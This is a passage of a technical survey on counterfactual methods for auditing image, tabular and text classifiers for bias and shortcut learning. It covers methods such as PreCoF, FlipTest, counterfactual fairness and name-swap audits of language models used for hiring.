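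The values for blond hair are much smaller. With ordinary training, a drop of 0.6 in the blond score would come with an average rise of about 0.03 in the "male" score. After GroupDRO, the same drop would come with a fall of 0.015. The value for blond hair changed from −0.052 to 0.025, which is more than the reported uncertainty of about 0.01, and its distance from zero halved. But nobody looking at one of these faces would notice a difference of 0.03, and large responses in opposite directions can also produce a small average.

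FLAC raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.93, which suggests that the baseline depended heavily on gender. Relative change moved only from −0.081 to −0.039. If the baseline did depend heavily on gender, relative change captured little of that dependence, which is another reason to doubt the measure.

The direction of the counterfactuals may be part of the explanation. Cohen and colleagues generate them by lowering the classifier's score, so a blond person becomes less blond. In the test by Joshi and colleagues, counterfactuals for the classifier trained on ordinary data also changed the gender of 5% of the blond people whose hair turned black, but 24% of the black-haired people whose hair turned blond. The two studies used different classifiers and generators, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, Cohen and colleagues might have found a much larger effect if they had also raised the blond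 score.

One good result for GroupDRO doesn't show that it works in general. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that independent benchmarks of such correction methods often gave mixed results, and that ordinary training sometimes did as well or better. GroupDRO also requires a group label for each training example. Labelling by hand is often impractical, and an automatic tool that Delzer and Bender tried had trouble when some groups were very small. Choosing the best model also became unreliable because the validation data contained so few examples from those groups. In their own comparison, methods that use explanations generally did better than GroupDRO and another established method. The most consistent method, which Bender had helped to develop, adds counterfactuals to the training data.

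### Counterfactual frequency tables

The measures so far test attributes that somebody has chosen. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, instead add up many small explanations to find out which parts of a picture matter most. One program divides each image into named segments, such as "rock", "tree" and "person". Another edits one segment at a time, for example by blurring it or painting over it. If the predicted class changes, the segment counts as a counterfactual. The table then lists, for each name l, the total

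CoF(l) = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[segment j of image i has the name l, and editing it changes the class]

Hinns and Martens tried this on a classifier that recognises activities. In its training images, all the climbers were on natural rock walls. The classifier got 99% of the training images right but only 21% of the test images, where the climbers were on artificial indoor walls. In the table made from the training images, rock accounted for 46% of the counterfactuals for climbing and the next segment, "tree", for 12%, so the shortcut was visible without the test images.

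Rare shortcuts are harder to find. In another test, the researchers added watermarks to 10% of the horse images in a dataset of horses and zebras, or about 5% of all the images. Removing the watermark changed the classifier's prediction in only 1.2% of the images, while editing trees changed it in 5.3%. An auditor reading this table from the top would see trees, grass, horses, people, sky and fences before watermarks.

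Dividing by how often each segment appears corrects for this. When a watermark was present, removing it changed the answer 24.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% for trees, and the watermark moved to the top of the table. But banners were close behind at 23.8% and rocks at 21.7%, although nobody had planted a shortcut with either. An auditor who didn't know about the watermarks would have had little reason to pick them out.

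The results also depend on the programs that find and edit the segments. The standard segmentation model in these tests has 133 names for segments, and "watermark" isn't one of them, so the researchers had to use a second program to find watermarks. Their painting program sometimes altered more than it should. When it replaced the water around a boat with grass, it also changed the passengers' faces and added text to the grass.

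A program cannot cut gender, age or race out of a photograph as segments, so a frequency table can at most cover things like glasses, hats or jewellery. The same division is still useful for protected attributes. In the hair-colour test, the planted correlation led to a change of gender in 40% of all black-haired people and in 77% of black-haired men, the only ones who had to change gender to fit the correlation.

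## Finding stand-ins for a protected attribute in tabular data

Suppose a lender's model never sees an applicant's gender. It approves everyone who earns at least £45,000 and rejects everyone else. Suppose also that women's incomes are spread evenly between £20,000 and £50,000, and men's between £30,000 and £60,000. The model then rejects 83% of the women and 50% of the men. An auditor has to decide whether income acts as a proxy for gender or the model is only responding to something that matters for repaying a loan.

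Tables are easier to edit than photographs because each feature has a name and a value. A program can change someone's income directly, without needing a generator to produce a realistic image. But the edited profile is harder to interpret than a photograph in which a woman's face has become a man's, because nobody can tell at a glance whether a higher income and a new occupation have made the profile more typical of men.

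### Which feature would have changed the decision

Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, compare the reasons for rejection in two groups. Their program takes each rejected person and changes one feature at a time. For a number such as income, it tries the values that divide the training data into tenths. For a category such as occupation, it tries up to ten of the most common values. A feature counts as an explanation for a person if changing it alone flips the decision. CoF(j, s) is the share of rejected people in group s for whom feature j is an explanation, and the score of the feature is

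PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, everyone else)

If a change in height would get all 100 rejected women hired but only 10 of 100 rejected men, height's score is the difference between the two shares, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The features with the highest scores are the candidate proxies.

In a made-up example, a model predicts that a pupil will fail if the pupil attends School 2 or has a low IQ. It predicts failure for four of five girls and three of five boys. Changing schools would flip the prediction for all four girls but only one of the three boys, so school scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The feature most closely tied to gender is the pupil's hobby, which scores 0 because the model ignores it. Goethals and colleagues contrast this score with an older measure that looks for features that could account for the gap between the groups. By that measure, hobby explains the whole gap.

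The same program can separate explicit bias, where the model uses the protected attribute directly, from implicit bias, where a neutral feature puts the protected group at a substantial disadvantage. To find explicit bias, the researchers train a model with the attribute and count the people whose prediction improves when only the attribute changes. To find implicit bias, they remove the attribute, retrain the model and compute PreCoF.

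They did this with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on five public datasets. In the table, the gap is the share of favourable predictions in the other group minus the share in the protected group.

| Data and protected group | Better prediction if only the attribute changes | Top candidate proxy | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it | Gap without the proxy either |
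|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in the US census, women | 13 women, 1 man | Marital status | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| Reoffending by young people in Catalonia, foreigners | 7 foreigners, no locals | National group | 0.175 | 0.119 | 0.010 |
| Violent crime in US communities, Black communities | None | Share of children born to parents who never married | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| School grades, girls | No girls, 3 boys | School | 0.043 | 0.115 | 0.066 |
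| Passing the bar exam, non-white students | 45 non-white, 3 white | Score on the law school admission test (LSAT) | 0.159 | 0.143 | 0.075 |

(The Catalan figure of 0.119 doesn't match the two rates printed beside it, which differ by only 0.06. The gap shrinks at each step either way.)

National group is the clearest proxy, since it is nearly equivalent to being foreign. Removing it almost eliminates the gap and lowers accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points. In the census data, removing marital status hardly helps, probably in part because the data also contain a "relationship" feature with the value "husband", which only men have. In the crime data, other features about family structure carry much the same information as the one removed.

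PreCoF can miss a proxy, as the lender in the opening example shows. A higher income would get every rejected applicant approved, so CoF is 100% for both women and men and income scores 0, although the model rejects far more women. The score compares the reasons for rejection among rejected people but does not account for how many there are. An auditor should also multiply each group's CoF by its rejection rate, which here gives 83% for women and 50% for men.

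A low score can also mean that one group is further from approval. In the bar exam data, almost every feature explained more rejections among white students than among non-white students. Rejected white students were closer to the decision boundary, so one change was more often enough to reverse the decision. Non-white students needed several changes at once, which PreCoF doesn't test. Goethals and colleagues left out a well-known German credit dataset because it had too few rejected people in each group.

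Unlike the image methods, PreCoF deliberately allows unrealistic counterfactuals. If every man in a hiring dataset were tall and every woman short, a tall woman would be unlike anyone in the data. A method limited to realistic profiles could never show that a rejected woman would have got the job if she were taller, which an auditor needs to know. Checking every feature also leaves a developer less freedom to pick a harmless explanation.

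### When approval changes the predicted gender

Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, look at whole profiles instead of single features. Their audit has three parts:

- The decision model f, trained without the protected attribute, approves or rejects applicants.
- A counterfactual generator changes a rejected applicant's profile until f approves it.
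- An attribute detector g, trained on the same features as f, predicts gender from a profile.

In their example, a bank rejects a young researcher called Anna. The generator changes the length of her employment contract, her monthly income and her regular transactions until the bank's model would approve the loan. If the detector classified her original profile as a woman's and classifies the approved one as a man's, the audit counts a flip. The flip rate is the confounding metric from the face experiments, calculated separately for each applicant x from k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k:

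CFlips(x) = (1/k) · Σ 1[g(cᵢ) ≠ g(x)]

For each rejected person, Cornacchia and colleagues generate 100 counterfactuals, which are similar profiles that the model approves, with DiCE, software developed by Mothilal and colleagues. In one setting, DiCE creates new profiles, and in another it picks real people from the dataset. A second classifier then predicts the gender of each profile, and the researchers calculate the share of each person's counterfactuals that are assigned to the other gender. They average this share over the rejected women and over the rejected men, then take the difference.

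On the census data, the detector predicted gender correctly about 85% of the time. The researchers then removed age, race and every feature whose correlation with a protected attribute exceeded 0.35. On this reduced data, the detector was still correct about 74% of the time, though always guessing "man" would have been correct 68% of the time. The table gives the difference between women's and men's flip rates for some of the decision models, in percentage points.

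| Decision model | Census data, invented profiles | Census data, real profiles | Reduced data, invented profiles | Reduced data, real profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.1 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 8.4 |
| XGBoost (combined decision trees) | 70.4 | 78.4 | 69.0 | 59.2 |
| Neural network | 71.3 | 78.0 | 92.4 | 89.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 8.0 | 53.9 | 33.2 | 85.8 |

With the ordinary models, a rejected woman usually needed a profile typical of men to get a favourable prediction, while rejected men kept a profile typical of men. However, the data seem to have included the "relationship" feature before correlated features were removed, so the models still had information on who was a husband. Removing correlated features improved the result for logistic regression but worsened it for the neural network.

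Adversarial debiasing trains a model so that a second network cannot predict the protected attribute from its output. On the full data, its difference was 8 points with invented profiles and 54 with real ones. The decision model was the same in both cases, so an auditor who used only one type of profile could have found either a small difference or a large one. Adversarial debiasing did worse than the ordinary models on a more common measure, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model correctly identifies. Its gap was 14 percentage points, compared with 6 for XGBoost.

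To find the proxies, Cornacchia and colleagues record how much each feature changed (ε) in each counterfactual and how much the detector's probability of "man" changed (δ). They then compute the correlation between ε and δ for each feature. On the reduced data, leaving clerical work and working longer hours were among the changes most strongly associated with a shift towards "man".

The correlation between the change in a feature and δ, the change in the probability of "man", can be high even when that probability usually falls as the feature rises. In the worked example, capital gains rise by 3,000, 2,200 and 1,200 in three counterfactuals, while δ is 0.6, −0.4 and −0.6. The correlation is 0.91 because larger rises go with higher values of δ, but the probability of "man" falls in two of the three cases. A feature can also correlate with δ because the generator tends to change it together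 with another feature that the detector uses.

For the lender, this audit gives the opposite result from PreCoF. Suppose the detector uses only income and predicts "man" above £40,000, halfway between the two groups' averages. The rejected women it classifies correctly earn less than £40,000, so raising their income to the £45,000 needed for approval always flips their predicted gender. The rejected men it classifies correctly already earn between £40,000 and £45,000, so their predicted gender never flips. The difference in flip rates is 100 percentage points, the maximum, even though the lender uses only income.

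The measure also doesn't account for how much a profile had to change. A companion paper, *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023), acknowledges this and adds a version that gives more weight to counterfactuals ranked closest to the original. In both versions, a flip shows that the detector rates approved profiles as more like men's, but not whether the lender had a good reason to prefer those profiles.

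### Pairing each woman with a man

An auditor could also compare each woman with a similar man and check whether the model treats them differently. Changing only an entry for gender wouldn't achieve this, because the rest of the profile would still be typical of a woman. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *FlipTest*, therefore use optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. It pairs every woman x with a counterpart T(x) so that the counterparts as a group have the same distribution of features as the men, and it makes the sum of the distances as small as possible:

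Σ d(x, T(x))

Black and colleagues approximate this pairing with a GAN, the type of generator Denton and colleagues used for faces. The flipset consists of the women whose decision differs from their counterpart's. The method then ranks the features most strongly associated with these differences, which gives the auditor a list of candidate proxies.

For the lender, one natural pairing matches women with men of the same income rank, so each woman's counterpart earns £10,000 more than she does. The third of women who earn between £35,000 and £45,000 are rejected while their counterparts are approved. No woman is approved while her counterpart is rejected.

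A different pairing can put different women in the flipset. Suppose women who earn more than £30,000 are paired with counterparts who earn the same, and the poorest third are paired with counterparts who earn £30,000 more. The average difference in income is again £10,000, so both pairings are equally good if d is the plain difference in income. The flipset still contains a third of the women, but now they are the poorest third. If d is the squared difference, only the pairing by rank minimises the sum. An auditor who wants to know which women the model harms therefore needs a good reason for the choice of distance.

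The women's counterparts have the same features as men overall, so the share of women who would gain approval minus the share who would lose it must equal the gap between the groups' approval rates, here 50% minus 17%. If the approval rates are equal, gains and losses balance, but the flipset may still contain many of both. FlipTest can therefore identify subgroups that a model may harm even when it meets the usual group criteria. In case studies that include predictive policing and hiring, *FlipTest* found examples of unfair behaviour that earlier tests had missed.

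### What a causal graph adds

A similar man is not necessarily the man a particular woman would have been. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask about the latter. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) gives the formal definition:

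P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A the protected attribute, X the person's other features and U the background factors the data do not record. The arrow means we set the attribute to a value and let everything it affects change accordingly. The equation must hold for every prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute.

To check this, an auditor can follow the steps that Dash and colleagues used for faces, with the background factors in place of the latent code. Unlike PreCoF, FlipTest and flip counting, these steps require a causal graph. In the lender example, the same incomes and decisions can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on the graph. If the graph has an arrow from gender to income and being a woman lowers a person's income by £10,000, the women who earn between £35,000 and £45,000 would have been approved if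 they had been men, so the model is unfair to them. If the graph has no such arrow, changing a woman's gender would not change her income, and the model is fair to everyone.

A model is certain to be counterfactually fair if it uses only features that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. For a model that assesses loan applications, this restriction might exclude income, occupation and education, leaving very little to predict with.

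Goethals and colleagues object that causal graphs rest on untestable assumptions. They also point out that anti-discrimination law in several countries doesn't require a causal link to the protected attribute, so a model could be counterfactually fair and still break the law. Kusner and colleagues argue that purely statistical criteria cannot show how unfairness arises. Both are right, and an auditor can use the simpler methods to find suspicious features and a causal graph to state explicitly what would make those features unfair.

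### Rules that summarise unfair decisions

If the causal graph is known, software can find unfair decisions and describe them in general terms. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small hiring program that uses only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, and favors low rank numbers. In the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to a person's college rank. Changing only ethnicity would never alter a decision, because ethnicity is not an input, but also adjusting the college rank to match altered the decision for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants.

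The researchers' tool, Remi, labels each pair of original and counterfactual as fair or unfair and trains a decision tree to predict the label. Every branch that ends in "unfair" becomes an if-then rule. The rule that accounts for the most unfair cases, 301 of 2,250, covers applicants with a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25 and about 12 to 15 years of experience, whose rank would rise to between 17.85 and 22.95 if their ethnicity changed. These applicants are near the hiring threshold, where a difference of 5 in college rank decides the outcome.

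The rules can also block decisions by making the program withhold its answer and pass the case to a person whenever an applicant matches a rule. This cut unfair automatic decisions from 2,250 to 2, but it also sent 2,670 applicants whom the program had treated fairly to review, more than half of all the cases sent.

The method works less well when nobody knows the underlying logic. For twelve neural networks trained on the census data, the rules covered between 41% and 84% of the unfair cases that a separate search had found. Each network needed more than 430 rules, with an average of 14 to 19 conditions per rule, so a person could read any single rule but would struggle to read the whole set.

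### The same decision for different reasons

A model can make the same decisions for men and women but base them on different criteria. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, describe a lender who approves men mainly for their credit scores and women mainly for their employment history. They argue that this violates the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act even if approval rates are equal.

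They pair each applicant with a real person from the other group who had the same actual outcome, such as repaying the loan, and the most similar financial features. For each person they then estimate how much every feature contributed to the model's score, using a method called integrated gradients:

IG_j(x; b) = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

The formula adds up the effect of feature j along a straight line from a reference profile b to the applicant's profile x. Both people in a pair need the same reference profile. Suppose one earns $60,000 and the other $62,000, and the average incomes in their groups are $50,000 and $55,000 respectively. If each income is measured from its own group's average, the two contribute in the ratio 10 to 7, even if the model treats income identically for both people. If both are measured from $50,000, the ratio is 10 to 12, which reflects the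 actual difference in income.

Popoola and Sheppard scale each list of contributions to length 1, giving g for the applicant and g̃ for the other person, and compute

CEC = ½ · ‖g − g̃‖

The score is 0 if the features contribute in the same proportions and 1 if they contribute in exactly opposite directions. On the German credit data, an ordinary neural network scored 0.56. Three methods for making decisions fairer scored about the same, but with them roughly 90% of people fell into the category "same decision, different reasoning", compared with 68% for the ordinary network. Popoola and Sheppard then trained a network with a penalty on the score, which reduced it from 0.56 to 0.21 on the German data and from 0.48 to 0.08 on the census data.

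But a high score does not prove that the model applies different standards. Suppose a model adds two features, with the same weights for everyone, and the reference profile is (0, 0). One applicant is at (1, 0) and the person paired with her is at (1, 1), so they agree on the financial feature used for matching and differ on the other. Their contributions are also (1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives a score of 0.38. On recent US mortgage data, the methods other than the researchers' own scored between 0.36 and 0.40.

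Popoola and Sheppard's artificial data raise the same doubt. They generated every label with one formula that used only financial features, and the ordinary network learned to predict the labels almost perfectly. The network still scored 0.29, and the audit placed 39% of people in the category "same decision, different reasoning". Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that differences between the paired people can raise the score, but say that good matches limit the effect. However, they match people only on the financial features, while the score includes all features. To show that a model applies different standards to men and women, an auditor would have to compare how it responds to the same change in the same feature, starting from otherwise similar profiles.

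### When the groups really differ

A feature may be over-represented among the explanations for one group because the groups differ in something relevant. If female loan applicants earn less than male applicants, and people who earn less are more likely to default, a lender who considers income will reject women more often for a reason other than gender. Goethals and colleagues accept that using such a feature may be justified, depending on the purpose. Height may be a reasonable criterion for hiring a firefighter, but in hiring a chief executive it would only be a proxy for gender.

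Some possible stand-ins are easy to check. If the census model relies on marriage and not on gender, changing "husband" to "wife" should leave the prediction the same. Checking others requires facts outside the data. White students have higher LSAT scores on average, and an auditor could test whether the scores predict success on the bar exam equally well for white and non-white students. But that wouldn't show whether the LSAT and the bar exam share the same bias.

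The school data show that a real difference can produce a misleading prediction. School was the top candidate proxy for girls, who attended the school coded MS more often. Girls there averaged 11.0 points and boys 10.0, while at the other school, GP, girls averaged 13.0 and boys 12.0. The objection is therefore correct that school carries real information about grades, and there is a good statistical reason for a model to use it.

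Girls did better than boys at both schools and overall, averaging 12.25 against 11.41. The averages imply that about 62% of girls and 70% of boys attended GP, the school with the higher average. A model given only the school would predict the same grade for every student there, so it would put boys about 0.2 points ahead on average, although girls were actually 0.8 points ahead. The random forest used other features too, but it made the same kind of error and predicted failure more often for girls.

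When gender was an input, the model could give girls some credit for doing better than boys at each school. That is why the three people who faced explicit bias were boys, and why the gap disadvantaging girls grew from 0.043 to 0.115 when the researchers removed gender. An auditor can test the objection in other data by comparing the gap in predictions with the gap in actual outcomes, provided the recorded outcomes are trustworthy.

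Goethals and colleagues compare this with the algorithm that predicted A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools. Its overall accuracy was good, but it gave strong pupils at weak schools lower marks than they deserved, because of how their classmates had performed.

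## Testing text classifiers with rewritten text and edited representations

Many words in a biography can indicate gender, so a program can't change it by editing a single field. Take the sentence "She studied at Wellesley, where she captained the softball team and helped new students settle in." Swapping the pronouns leaves the women's college and softball in place. A classifier that relies on those details will give the same output as before, so the swap does not reveal that reliance. A language model asked to make the sentence about a man might write "He studied at Amherst, where he captained the baseball team and mentored new students." This removes the other signs of a woman, but "mentored" also sounds more senior than "helped settle in", and a change in the classifier's output may be due to that difference.

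A word swap leaves every other word unchanged. A rewrite can change the wording but is supposed to keep the facts the same. A third method leaves the text alone and edits the list of numbers the classifier uses to represent it, changing only the part that helps to predict the attribute.

### Swapping identity words

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that predict whether an online comment is toxic. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. The protected attribute belongs to the people a comment mentions, not to its author.

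They trained neural networks on Wikipedia comments and measured the average change in the score f when one identity word replaces another:

gap(x) = E|f(x) − f(x′)|

Taking the absolute value keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. On short, non-toxic comments from another forum, the gap was 0.140, so a swap moved the score by 14 percentage points on average.

Garg and colleagues concentrate on non-toxic comments because swapping an identity term in a toxic comment can change the correct label. "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a classifier should score them differently. The gap on toxic comments was 0.241, but some of that difference is probably correct.

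Three methods aim to close the gap between a classifier's scores for a comment and for the same comment with its identity words swapped. The first replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder, the second adds swapped comments to the training data, and the third penalises the classifier during training for scoring the two versions differently.

| Training | Gap for 35 words used in training | Gap for words held out |
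|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Swapped comments added | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The placeholder necessarily closes the gap, but only for words on the list. It also raised the score of "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.61, the same as the score of the sentence with "gay". With the strong penalty, both sentences scored 0.14. However, the penalised classifier did worse on toxic comments that mention an identity: it got 83 wrong that the ordinary classifier had got right, and corrected only 20 of the ordinary classifier's errors. One of the researchers judged that swapping the identity word would have changed the right answer in 27 of the 83.

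### Biographies without pronouns

For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies and trained classifiers to predict which of 28 occupations each person had. They then removed first names and swapped words like "she" and "he". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies when the classifier used only which words occur, 12.2% when it averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), and 4.6% when it was a recurrent neural network.

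Many of the changes followed stereotypes. Among men's biographies that the first classifier correctly labelled "paralegal" after the swap, 7.1% had been "attorney" before it. Among women's biographies correctly labelled "surgeon" after the swap, 4.8% had been "professor" and 3.8% "physician". (The paper describes these as shares of a smaller group, the biographies that became correct only after the swap. But then the shares for each occupation would have to add up to 100%, and the published ones are far too small.)

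De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the swap doesn't show what the classifier would predict if the person were of the other gender, because much else in the biography might also differ.

To find out how much other words reveal gender, they deleted first names, pronouns and titles, and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. On biographies balanced by gender and occupation, these classifiers were right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative words included "women", "husband" and "mother". A network trained to predict occupation from the stripped biographies also put more weight on "women" than one trained on the full text, much as a classifier trained on tabular data puts more weight on a proxy when the protected column is deleted.

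Swapping pronouns can never change the output of the word-based classifier trained on stripped text, because pronouns are no longer among its inputs. An auditor who relied on this test would pass the classifier, even though the tendency for women to do worst in occupations with few women had barely weakened. The correlation between the share of women in an occupation and women's advantage in being correctly identified fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

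### Names on job applications

Employers can use a general-purpose language model as a classifier by giving it a résumé and asking for a yes or no. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models this way with 6,006 real US job postings. For each posting, the researchers invented four pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans.

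OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training of the models reversed the gaps, but the comparison can't isolate that cause and includes only one model from 2023.

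The gaps also don't show how many individual decisions changed. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the two applicants got different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Some of the differences may have nothing to do with race. Testing pairs of two white names would show how often a different name changes the answer even when the race implied by the name stays the same.

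Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. This result doesn't rule out small effects. When the researchers planted a disadvantage of half a place in the triage rankings, they measured it as 0.48 places, but they couldn't reliably distinguish a planted tenth of a place from zero. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured in the rankings.

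Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the most obvious side-by-side test is useless, because the models always ranked four applications equal when only the names differed. The models did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, and usually described even that task as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on candidates of varying quality, rotating the names so that each group appeared equally often at each level.

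Comparing résumés with and without a name can't replace comparing résumés with different names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one model rated an underqualified applicant lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, which suggests that the model was responding to the presence of any name.

Names are also a narrow cue, and they can suggest social class as well as race. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. A model whose output doesn't change with names may still be affected by dialect or by the way a résumé is written.

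### Rewriting the whole passage

Priest (2026) tested the effect of writing style in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*. Two language models rewrote 1,000 consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles each, combining age, region, education and social class, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then chose among no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment.

Complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-class style did slightly better, but no gap between groups in the share of payments exceeded half a percentage point. Individual decisions were less stable, with two versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about payment 2.6% to 6.3% of the time.

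Priest could distinguish this instability from bias because each style had two independent rewrites, one from each model. For one of the systems, style effects that appeared in both sets accounted for only an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from which model had done the rewriting, chance differences in wording and the order of the answer options. An auditor with only one rewrite per style could not have separated the effects of style from these other sources of variation.

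The rewrites also sometimes changed the facts. Two other language models compared a sample with the originals, and one flagged changes that could affect the decision in 3.3% of cases, the other in 11.7%. Altered facts explain only part of the variation in decisions, because decisions also varied among rewrites that neither model had flagged.

### Finding shortcuts nobody listed

All these tests start from an attribute that somebody chose. UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead uses a language model to suggest what to test. The program looks for superficial patterns in training text, checks whether a classifier uses them, and retrains the classifier to depend on them less.

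GPT-4o first reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The code might check, for example, whether the text contains a word from a list of religions. From 5,000 examples in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns, of which 223 remained after duplicates and those with faulty code were removed.

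The program then runs each pattern on the examples and uses Fisher's exact test to check whether the pattern is associated with a label. With 223 patterns and two labels there are 446 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, up to about 22 would pass by chance even if no pattern had anything to do with toxicity. UNMASK therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

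p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · 0.05/446

It accepts the first k results, which is meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries among them below 5%. If only one result passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0001, but if a hundred pass, the hundredth may have a p-value as high as 0.011. Accepted patterns must also raise the odds of the label at least 1.5-fold and pass again on examples held out of the first round. The ten best go on to the next stage.

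So far this shows only a correlation in the data. To see whether the classifier uses a pattern, UNMASK first looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the classifier follows it unusually often. GPT-4o then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's own code confirms the removal, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judges the label without knowing what it should be. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The effect is the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label y:

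Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

A pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is significant at the 1% level. All ten patterns met both criteria for toxicity classifiers built on two standard language networks, BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows the change in the probability of "toxic", in percentage points, for six of them.

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
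|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 | −47.8 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 |

These figures overstate the effect of single patterns. If a comment contained both a religious word and an insult, GPT-4o tried to remove both, and the whole drop counted towards each. A stricter test on BERT removed one pattern at a time. Nine of the ten patterns still passed, and interjections failed.

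The table also shows that the program can't identify which patterns a classifier ought to ignore. The largest effect came from insults, which are a good sign of toxicity. The table doesn't show whether the classifier treats one religion worse than another, because the rewrites remove the mention of religion, whereas Garg's swaps would replace one religion with another. The ten patterns covered six of the eight identities annotated in CivilComments but missed "male" and "female", so an auditor interested in gender would have had to test for it separately.

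Ravuru and Srivastava also tested classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The pattern with the strongest association was "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, which raised the odds of "contradiction" tenfold. The test did not show that either classifier used this pattern, but this is weak evidence that they ignore it, since there were only 27 usable rewrites. There is better evidence that BERT used three other patterns that RoBERTa did not, although both had learned from the same data.

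To reduce the dependence, UNMASK sorts the training examples by label and by whether a pattern is present, takes the same number from each group, and retrains only the classifier's last layer. On CivilComments, BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of identity and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled identities reached 70.1% on the worst-performing combination.

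The result depends on the retraining method. With another method, UNMASK's patterns gave 66.0%, while a list of ten words associated with the labels gave 69.3%. UNMASK's version made fewer mistakes on harmless comments that mention an identity but more on toxic ones. Garg and colleagues found the same trade-off.

### Editing the classifier's representation

BERT turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, from which a simple linear classifier can predict a label. In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) edit this list so that it resembles the list for a text about someone of another gender or race.

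They first compute how each number varies with the attribute. For two genders this gives a single direction, which runs from the average of the women's texts to the average of the men's. They split x into the part along this direction, x∥, and the remainder, x⊥. Then, using only texts about men, they fit a linear regression that predicts x∥ from x⊥, and they do the same for women. The counterfactual for gender z keeps the remainder and replaces the rest with the prediction:

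x(z) = x⊥ + W(z)x⊥ + b(z)

W(z) and b(z) are the coefficients of the regression for that gender.

Erasing the attribute means stopping at x⊥, from which no linear classifier can predict gender better than a constant guess. In the two-feature example with 50% agreement between smiling and gender, erasure moves the unsmiling woman from (−1, −1) to (−1, 0), between the two groups. The counterfactual moves her to (−1, 1), giving her the average man's value on the group feature. Erasure can show that an attribute affects the classifier's output. With three racial groups, a counterfactual can also show whether changing "white" to "Black" has a different effect from changing "white" to "Asian".

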